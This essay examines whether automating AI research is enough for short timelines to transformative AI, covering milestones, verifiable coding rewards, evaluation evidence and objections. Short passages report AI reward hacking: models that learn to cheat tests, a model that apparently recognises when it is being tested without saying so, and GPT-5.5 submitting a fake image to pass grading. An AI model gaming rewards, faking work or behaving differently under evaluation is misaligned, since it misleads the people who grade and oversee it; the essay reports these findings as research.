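# Whether automating AI research is enough for short timelines to transformative AI

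## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually because it can do most human work. Timelines are forecasts of when it will arrive, and people with short timelines expect it within a few years. An obvious objection to short timelines is that human work is so varied. An AI that could do most of it would have to teach, nurse, negotiate, repair machines and run companies, and today's systems are far better at some of these than at others.

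One argument for short timelines goes round the objection. On this view AI companies do not need a system that can do every job. They need one that can do enough of a single job, AI research and development (AI R&D), meaning the research and engineering by which people design, train, test and improve new AI models. Such a system would speed up the making of its successors, and the successors would pick up everything else. In premises:

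1. AI R&D consists of a fairly small set of tasks, nearly all of them digital.
2. AI systems can soon come to do enough of those tasks, coding above all.
3. Once they do, AI progress speeds up substantially.
4. Faster progress soon yields AI with the abilities that the earlier systems lacked.

Whether AI R&D is a small, self-contained set of tasks depends on what researchers do all day, and on whether doing it well already takes an intelligence broad enough for most other jobs. It is easier to test whether AI can do enough of the work. Evaluators have compared AI systems with human experts in engineering and research judgement, and have run controlled trials of programmers with and without AI. AI companies also publish figures on their own use of AI.

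The most direct evidence for the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it unusually deep access. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's current pace of progress at about twice its historical rate. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Estimating how much further the speed-up could go requires growth models and evidence on how tightly computing power limits research.

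The least supported step in the argument is the claim that faster progress would lead to all the remaining abilities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants in a July 2025 workshop disagreed about this step. Some thought it obvious that an AI highly capable at AI R&D would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data and adaptation.

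The premises also have to hold together. A person who gives each of them an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain only about 41%. (Rejecting the chain does not by itself make timelines long, because AI might reach the same abilities without any help from automated research.)

### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that companies train first to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and then to hold conversations and carry out tasks. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes two ways to improve these models. Companies can use more computing power, usually with more data, as with GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. They can also improve the software, which here means everything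 except the hardware, including the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the choice of data and the tools around the finished model. Part of the software gain is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less computing power. OpenAI found that between 2012 and 2017 the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition systems at the same level of performance fell to one eighteenth.

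The work on software goes in a loop. Someone has an idea, such as a change to the architecture or a new mix of training data. The team tries it on small models first, because experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, is scarce and a full-sized failure is expensive. For each trial, the team writes and debugs the code and makes it run fast on the chips. Ideas that work in these trials go into a large training run, which can take months, while engineers watch for crashes. The team then evaluates the new model on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and in safety tests, and its failures suggest what to try next.

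At most frontier companies, research scientists and research engineers share this work. In the breakdown by Toner and colleagues, the scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. The engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments running, find efficiency gains, collect datasets and build the simulated environments in which models practise. The two jobs overlap considerably. Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate. From easiest to hardest, these are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and strategy and leadership, which includes setting the direction of the research. Fundraising, hiring and buying computers fall outside this core work, though no company could do the research without them.

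The argument depends heavily on how much progress comes from the lower rungs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks most of it does. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that the field mostly advances when people scale up part of a working system, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale again. Ideas as large as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, are rare. If Clark is right, an uncreative AI could still advance the field, though more slowly than one with ideas of its own. Clark's evidence, largely benchmark scores, is much stronger for engineering than for research, and Clark concedes that nobody yet knows how much of the research AI can automate.

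### From Good's machine to AI 2027

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, gave the classic statement of the idea of machines designing machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965; passage reproduced at organism.earth). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, such a machine "could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything else.

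Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, including machine design. In the short-timelines argument, which later writers took some time to reach, skill at machine design comes first and the other abilities follow.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke Good's single leap into small steps in a 2023 draft report. The post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson assumed capabilities rise continuously as training compute grows and algorithms improve. In the model, AI takes over R&D tasks a few at a time, so it speeds up research before it can do all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman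 AI within a year after that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, narrowed the requirement in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, the claim is that a massive increase in research progress requires automating only AI research, not everything. After a few more years of growth in computing power, companies could run as many as 100 million AI researchers, each equivalent to a human one. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that they could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. That would multiply effective compute (training compute times the gains from better algorithms) by 100,000 or more. Aschenbrenner lists the main obstacles, including limited compute for experiments and ideas that get harder to find, but judges that none would definitively slow progress.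 Much of the later dispute is about that judgement.

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they have since raised to about 75%.

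### Help, replacement and runaway progress

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims of very different strength: that AI helps AI researchers, that AI replaces them, and that AI progress accelerates without limit.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps with AI research. When Toner and colleagues held their workshop, frontier companies were already using their own best models for research, often before releasing them to the public. One researcher at the workshop described well-chosen tasks on which a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken a person hours.

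Replacement would mean that AI systems run the entire process, from choosing a question to training the next model. When AI systems design and build more capable successors, people call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers see a large gap between today's coding agents, which respond to engineers who organise, direct and evaluate the work, and agents that manage the whole process.

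Runaway progress is an even stronger claim, because each doubling of capability would have to take less time than the one before. If that happened through better AI software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. Even here, "without limit" is imprecise, because in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by several of the people behind AI 2027, capabilities eventually level off at the limits of intelligence.

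The statements need not be true together, and Toner and colleagues sketch several ways in which they might not be. AI could automate coding and the running of experiments but not the invention of new research programmes, in which case the work left to humans would limit the speed of progress, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Or the field could move very fast but still depend on people, because researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of contribution which AI cannot yet make. AI could also take over more and more of the work while progress still fizzles out, because each round of improvement is too small to drive the next. Automation feeds on itself only in the scenario they call the explosion, in which research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive as humans alone could make it.

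Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, blurs these distinctions. The post places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration", and its main evidence is the doubled pace at Anthropic. But human researchers are still at work at Anthropic. The doubling is strong evidence that AI helps a great deal, but Linch is extrapolating in claiming that the gain will grow to fourfold and eightfold.

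The argument for short timelines requires AI to speed up progress more than ordinary help would, but much less than a runaway process would. If AI doubled the pace of progress and kept it there, progress that would have taken ten years would take five, without any company having to replace its researchers.

### Milestones

Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

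Two milestones from the AI Futures Project recur throughout the debate. The Automated Coder arrives first in its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project had earlier expressed the same idea in a form that can be used in a model, requiring that AI coders working alone with 5% of the company's computing power get as much done as the human coders would without any AI. This condition is weaker than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests, because the company might still gain a good deal from its human engineers, as long as it would lose more by giving up the AI.

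Unlike an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher must have research taste, which is skill at choosing research problems, designing informative experiments and interpreting their results. Roughly, a company would prefer having this AI and no human researchers to having the world's best human team and no AI. Lifland and colleagues now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The definition used for modelling requires the AI to qualify as an Automated Coder and, using 1% of the company's computing power, to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher.

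Both replaced more demanding definitions. AI 2027's Superhuman Coder had to do the work of a company with 30 copies of each of its coders, every copy as good as the company's best coder and 30 times faster. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* counted implementing experiments as part of that job, but not choosing which ones to run.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, instead asks how far output would fall if the humans were gone. Cotra observes that in every major sector the answer has always been 100%. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what farmers can grow, but if no human could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. Cotra's first milestone, adequacy, comes when machines alone can make any progress. Parity comes when losing the AI would slow a field more than losing all its people. Supremacy comes when the people do more harm than good,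 as in chess, where a human partner now only wastes a computer's resources.

Suppose a company's research moves at a pace of 100 with staff and AI together, and at 30 with staff alone. AI that could work alone at a pace of 5 would have reached adequacy, above 30 it would have reached parity, and above 100 supremacy. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" as the point where firing the technical staff would slow research by less than 25%, which here means the AI alone works at a pace above 75. The Automated Coder is close to parity, but only for coding, while the Superhuman AI Researcher has to beat a much better human team than the company employs.

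In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached even adequacy at AI research. Giant teams of AI agents with no humans would likely get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra was not sure of this, and noted that it would be hard to tell when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just do it. Seven months later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The two views are compatible, because what a company would lose without its AI is separate from what it would lose without its people, and both losses can be very large. By Cotra's reckoning, farming would probably lose well over 90% of its yields without machines, and it would lose all of them without people. AI progress could therefore speed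 up substantially before AI reaches any of Cotra's milestones.

Cotra applies the three grades to both AI research and AI production (the whole chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power plants behind the models), which makes six milestones. In an early wording of the post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains how automating research would lead to automating production. AI systems that had reached supremacy in research would likely learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, including the skills to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. Automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Cotra offers these steps as best guesses, and the later ones depend on AI learning from much less data.

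## Why AI research might be automated before most other work

The short-timelines argument depends on AI research being automated before most other work. If AI could do AI research only once it could already do most other jobs, automating research would come too late to shorten the timeline. Most of the reasons proponents give for expecting this order are stronger for the engineering in AI R&D than for deciding what to research.

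### Work without robots

AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so an AI system with access to code and chips can carry out a whole machine-learning experiment. A biologist, by contrast, has to handle cells and wait for them to grow. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett judged that only six of the 14 tasks a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. They conclude that research is hard to automate, but much of that difficulty comes from laboratory work, which AI research doesn't involve.

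This advantage over physical work may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the relative capabilities of the best robot-control system rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Robots are still slow, though, and most of the real-robot tasks Playground tracks remain unsolved.

Accounting and design are also done on computers, so being digital does not by itself set AI research apart. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling, video and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in July 2026 the best agent completed 16.1% of them to a standard a paying client would accept. The best result eight months earlier was 2.5%. Progress is fast, but AI still could not do most of this purely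 digital work.

### How a checkable reward trains a coding model

Unlike most freelance work, code can be checked by a computer. This makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This takes so many attempts that human graders would be far too slow and expensive.

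The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) defines a verifiable coding task as a precise description, a software project in which the model can run code, and tests that check whether the result is correct. The model makes several separate attempts at the task, reading files, editing code and running it. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a program then copies the permitted edits into a clean version of the project, rebuilds it and runs the tests. An attempt receives no reward if the project fails to build or misses any requirement.

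The training algorithm then compares the attempts with one another. In a widely used method called GRPO, each attempt *i* with reward *R* gets an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two pass and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need a large number of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

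AI developers can get large numbers of training tasks that can be graded without human help. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training in batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, all graded automatically. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces how collections of such tasks grew to about a million, starting from a first set built from real bug reports and feature requests.

Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, reports Wei's claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the results are to check. Checking is easy when answers are objectively right or wrong, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the score is graded so that good answers can be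 ranked.

Some AI engineering meets all five conditions. One example is the design of kernels, the low-level code that carries out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A computer can check that a kernel's output is correct and time how fast it runs, which Clark notes makes kernel design unusually suited to AI. A proposal for a new line of research meets hardly any of the conditions. Wei's example of work that is harder to check than to do is a scientific hypothesis, which takes little time to propose and can take years to test.

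The recent record broadly fits Wei's principle. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. On these three, reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained models for such conditions, though it had too little early data to be confident of detecting a change. Since a computer scores WeirdML too, having checkable results is probably not enough for faster progress unless companies also train models for that kind of task.

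### Flawed tests and missing ones

Even for code, tests can be wrong. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites research in which incorrect programs passed a benchmark's tests, and other work on tests that were too restrictive. Clark points out that when cheating is the best way to get the reward, training teaches the model to cheat. Passing tests is also a crude measure, because a careful solution and a clumsy one earn the same reward.

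Developers are working on these problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one AI judge that looks for tests enforcing requirements that aren't in the instructions, and another that looks for requested behaviour the tests don't enforce. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models compare the debugging in their own attempts when those attempts had the same test results. Adding these comparisons to the reward improved performance on two coding benchmarks.

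Much AI research has no test for success. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Feedback is also slow when only a large training run can show whether an idea works at full scale.

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this unevenness will favour research on capabilities over research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Capability researchers can have an AI system work to raise a coding or mathematics score, but alignment researchers want properties such as honesty and a lack of interest in power, which are hard to define and harder to score. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Lermen cites measurements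 on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Probes of the network's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

Incorrect programs sometimes pass their tests, so Lermen overstates the contrast with alignment work in writing that models cannot fake high performance on capability tasks. Some alignment work can also be scored, and Lermen acknowledges a benchmark in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Clark describes a small experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents beat a human-designed baseline on a problem about supervising AI systems, though the result did not carry over to a production model. Those agents were trying to raise a score, which is consistent with Lermen's explanation. The experiment also suggests that alignment researchers could automate more of their field by finding good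 ways to score it. The imbalance between capability and alignment work strengthens the case that automation would shorten timelines, because capability research produces stronger models.

### Data and expertise

AI companies have plenty of code to train on. Public repositories contain finished programs and the history of changes to them, and the companies turn both into training tasks. Research papers are also public, but they mostly present polished results and leave out how the researchers chose their experiments or why they dropped the alternatives.

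Frontier AI research is also a tiny and very new occupation. O*NET, the standard US database of jobs, covers about 1,000 occupations, and the closest to frontier AI research is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list of over 60 tasks, but had to rely on existing literature and brainstorming.

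The companies have better records. The forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* mentions the histories of their private code repositories, and their experiment logs and internal discussions may preserve some of the reasoning behind decisions. But the largest decisions are rare. A company that starts only a few very large training runs a year will have few examples of choosing one well, even with careful records.

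The same post argues that AI companies will find it easiest to automate the job they know best. Their engineers can tell whether a coding task is realistic and whether a solution is a cheat, but the companies would have to bring in underwriters to build equally good tasks for insurance underwriting. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, written in 2025, attributes the early lead of coding agents largely to companies' focus on automating their own work. It says the industry was too small to pursue many priorities at once, and that coding agents were basically the only competent agents so far.

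### What companies stand to gain

The best models are expensive to run, so companies will tend to use them first where human labour costs most. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 cost over $31 per task on a difficult test of office work. That would be a lot for a task a clerk could do in 20 minutes, but it is less than four minutes' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year, or roughly $500 per working hour.

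AI research is also lightly regulated, and a company can use a new model on its own code without first finding customers for it. Mistakes are usually tolerable. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* compares research with surgery. A researcher's best ideas matter far more than the number of bad ones, so a model that occasionally has brilliant ideas could be useful in research long before anyone would trust it to perform surgery.

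Companies have said they want to automate this work. Clark reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research, and OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*, reports that OpenAI says it has met this goal. An automated intern would still fall far short of a researcher who sets the direction of the work.

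Erdil and Barnett think AI companies have more incentive to automate other work before AI research. They estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and that much of the benefit of research goes to firms other than the one that paid for it. They therefore expect AI companies to make more money from agents that browse the web and operate office software. However, these figures cover research in the whole economy and do not measure what an AI company gains when faster research gives it a better model than its rivals.

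AI companies have two incentives to build coding agents, because they can sell them to customers and use them to speed up their own work. An AI with excellent research taste would have far fewer outside buyers, so the incentive to build one would depend more on its usefulness inside the company.

### Whether office work comes first

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, partly because they think a researcher's whole job requires very broad abilities. But work that is routine for people can be hard for AI. In a test that The Decoder covered, Claude Fable 5 scored highest but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could find only by combining several sources.

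Such work is also hard to grade automatically, which makes it harder to train AI to do. When the Remote Labor Index tried using AI graders in place of people, the graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

However, AI can already do some routine tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on their own research group's regular work, from graphic design to planning research projects. They left out basic chart-making because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, doing better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a November follow-up, *How good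 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. On this evidence, AI takes over well-defined tasks first, in both offices and research groups, and AI research will be automated early only to the extent that it consists of such tasks.

### Engineering and invention

Clark divides AI research into engineering and invention. In May 2026 Clark judged that AI could already automate large parts of the engineering, perhaps all of it. Engineering includes much of what people call research, such as choosing which settings of an experiment to vary and rerunning it with those changes. Invention means ideas that change how the whole field works, such as the transformer or the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a network runs for any given input. Clark thought AI could not yet produce ideas that radical, and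 found only preliminary signs that it might.

Most of those signs came from mathematics and computer science. In one project, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems, obtained 13 solutions and considered one of them mildly interesting. AI has since produced far stronger mathematics, but Clark had already cautioned that these two fields might be unusually suited to AI. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but to find out whether a new architecture is as good as the transformer, researchers have to train models with it at larger and larger scales.

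Researchers made a similar distinction two years earlier. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, all the participants focused on software engineering when they predicted what AI would automate. The two most optimistic expected that within five years agents would write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions that people would still supply. Their accounts of how they spent their working time suggested that this could automate half or more of their jobs.

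## Whether automating AI research already takes near-general intelligence

If AI takes over half of a researcher's job, the other half may still draw on abilities people use in every kind of intellectual work, such as planning, dealing with colleagues and noticing mistakes. If so, an AI that could do all of AI research could also do most other desk jobs, and automating research would do little to shorten timelines.

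### Skills missing from the job description

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this objection in several 2025 pieces. For their Epoch AI essay, they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone physically present. Much of the work fell outside the first group. They concluded that, laboratory work aside, a full replacement for a researcher would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with a team and carry out long, complicated projects, all of which a project manager also needs to do.

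They made a similar argument about programming, where AI is strongest. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, observe that models already beat most human engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet engineers keep coding agents on a very short leash. It is hard to grade automatically whether an agent has understood a customer with only a vague idea of the product, whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an early design choice will trap the project later. To remove the need for human engineers altogether, developers would have to build a "drop-in remote worker" that could do nearly everything a person does at a computer. Software engineering might therefore be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it finishes. (The three wrote this for Mechanize, their company, which aims to build the richer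 training environments they say are missing.)

In the recorded conversation *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Barnett explain why people overlook these skills. They appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. Erdil bases his version on how much people differ in ability. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency combined to get from a middling club player's chess to a world champion's, although the two players' brains are about the same size. Erdil infers that evolution never optimised people for chess. By contrast, almost everyone can adapt a plan when circumstances change, which suggests that evolution did optimise that ability and that machines will struggle to match it. Because almost everyone has this ability, it seems too ordinary to count as a skill. Their example was Claude playing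 Pokémon in early 2025. It took about 72 hours to get out of one cave, although it could have explained what to do from the many walkthroughs online.

Erdil says the evolutionary argument describes only a tendency, with exceptions, and the Pokémon example is now out of date. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store during 2027.

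The related complaint that benchmarks cover the easy part of a job has held up better. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped build. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, while AI's effects on the economy stayed muted. Slow adoption could explain some of that gap, but engineers' accounts also suggest that tests miss important parts of the work. An analysis that Willison (2026) quotes found three bottlenecks in those accounts: deciding what to build, verifying and taking responsibility for the result, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do either.

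### One project, step by step

It is easier to judge how much of AI research depends on such skills by looking at a single project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was how to detect that the data going into TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, have drifted from the data it learned from. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and credits for renting chips.

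At an AI company, somebody would also have to choose the question and win computing power for it. With those steps added, the project looks roughly like this:

| Step | What it takes | Needs broad competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Knowing what the company needs and what others are already trying | Yes |
| Negotiate for computing power | Persuading people who want the same chips for their own projects | Yes |
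| Read earlier work and list possible detectors | Knowledge of the field | No |
| Write the code and get it running | Programming and debugging | No |
| Run and monitor the experiments | Spotting errors and odd numbers | Mostly no |
| Interpret a failed experiment | Judging whether the idea or the test was at fault | Partly |
| Notice that the question or approach is wrong | Stepping back from the plan and abandoning finished work | Yes |
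| Write up the result | Knowing what readers need | Partly |

The agent did well at the steps that need only narrow skills. It reviewed the literature and proposed ideas similar to the authors' first attempts. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Of the 11 team collaborators who gave predictions, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

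The project went wrong when the agent had to interpret its results. After a few detectors failed in small tests, the agent dropped its original ideas and committed to a paper with a negative conclusion. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called the step from a few failed signals to the claim that none could work "a huge leap". AI reviewers rejected the draft through ten rounds of revision, but the agent never fundamentally changed its approach. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent, and Nguyen scored the paper 1 out of 6. The other project failed in much the same way, as did a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models have come out since.

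Leaving most of a budget unspent on a failing project has little to do with machine learning, and looks like the weakness in planning and execution that Erdil and Barnett had in mind. Knowing how many failed tests settle a question may be different, because a model might learn that from thousands of examples in one field without getting better at negotiating or running a shop. So a step can be very hard for today's AI without requiring general intelligence.

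Some steps might also disappear once AI does the work. Epoch AI notes that human researchers write memos summarising their findings, but AI systems may not need to if they have other ways of communicating with one another. A company could also give each agent a fixed share of its chips, so that nobody would have to negotiate over them. An AI can therefore automate the research without being able to do everything in a researcher's job.

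### Paleka's reply

A table of steps also leaves out work that fits no neat category. Daniel Paleka calls this work "dark matter" in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, and writes that large research projects contain a lot of it. A researcher who posts as leogao writes in *leogao's Shortform* that people doing novel research spend most of their time fixing "random stupid things". Experience only changes what those things are, from trouble installing software as a beginner to getting lost in the details of a complicated distributed training run as an expert.

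Paleka thinks taste and the ability to come up with ideas are even bigger obstacles, because nobody really knows how to train for them. Paleka therefore accepts much of what Erdil and Barnett say about how hard it is to automate research completely. The disagreement is over whether that matters for the pace of progress. In Paleka's view, companies can gain a great deal by making human researchers faster, and they can do it without inventing anything new in machine learning. The tasks to aim at include:

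- turning a researcher's instructions into code, and working out what the researcher meant;
- running experiments and fixing minor faults along the way;
- checking for bugs, suspicious logic and anomalies in the data;
- watching experiments and raising the alarm when something looks wrong.

These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time. Companies can produce plenty of training examples for them with clear rewards, and can also record their own researchers at the keyboard and train models to imitate them. With help from these models, a researcher finds out sooner whether an idea works and can move on to the next. Tests of AI working alone would mostly fail to measure the time this saves.

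Interviews from 2024 support Paleka about which parts of research take the most time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, participants' accounts suggested that forming hypotheses is quick and coding and debugging are slow. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which saves computing power by relating each word to only some of the others. Six of the eight participants thought that AI able to do sample tasks of this kind would automate a substantial part of their work. Another estimate was much lower, at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

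Paleka's title goes too far, however. Failures at autonomous research show which steps people still have to do, and by Amdahl's law those steps limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team behind the two-paper experiment, warns that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would raise the overall pace only a little.

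### Dividing the work

A reader's comment under *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* criticises Erdil and Barnett for treating work as either automated or not, which leaves out people and AI doing a task together. Epoch AI's more recent list of AI R&D tasks allows for this by rating each task from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and at 4 it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. If every task at a company were at 4, its researchers might be several times as productive even though no task was fully automated.

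Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, measured what people add to one kind of research task, building a benchmark. An AI agent designed ten test problems, then spent ten rounds watching other models attempt them, reading criticism from AI judges and revising the problems. The agent could do this without human help, but the benchmark it produced was far too easy, and Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the process, scored 98 out of 100 on it. In other runs a person gave some direction. One of the benchmarks tested whether AI can tell if a paper's authors have properly answered a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 when the person had described the goal in a single sentence, and 65.9 when the person had written a detailed specification and picked the source material.

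The comparison is rough, because the unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject. On a second benchmark, about avoiding dead-end research ideas, detailed direction lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Still, the people did little beyond deciding what to measure and how, and the agent did the building. This division of work is close to the one Paleka recommends.

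Many researchers expect such a period of collaboration. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first speeds up programming and then becomes more autonomous. The paper divides this path into three stages: AI makes researchers faster, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One participant thought the step from coding to research was small, since a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". The participants were not typical AI researchers, though. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues had looked for some of them through papers on recursive self-improvement.

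### A narrow system

Another reply to Erdil and Barnett is that an AI could be superhuman at the work of AI companies and still be poor at most other jobs. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models become good at whatever they can practise. Code is unusual because the training data contain the work itself, whereas for most jobs they contain only descriptions of the work and advice about it. For example, Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion, but Reed finds that it doesn't play very well. If Reed is right, AI could automate AI research without being able to run a large company.

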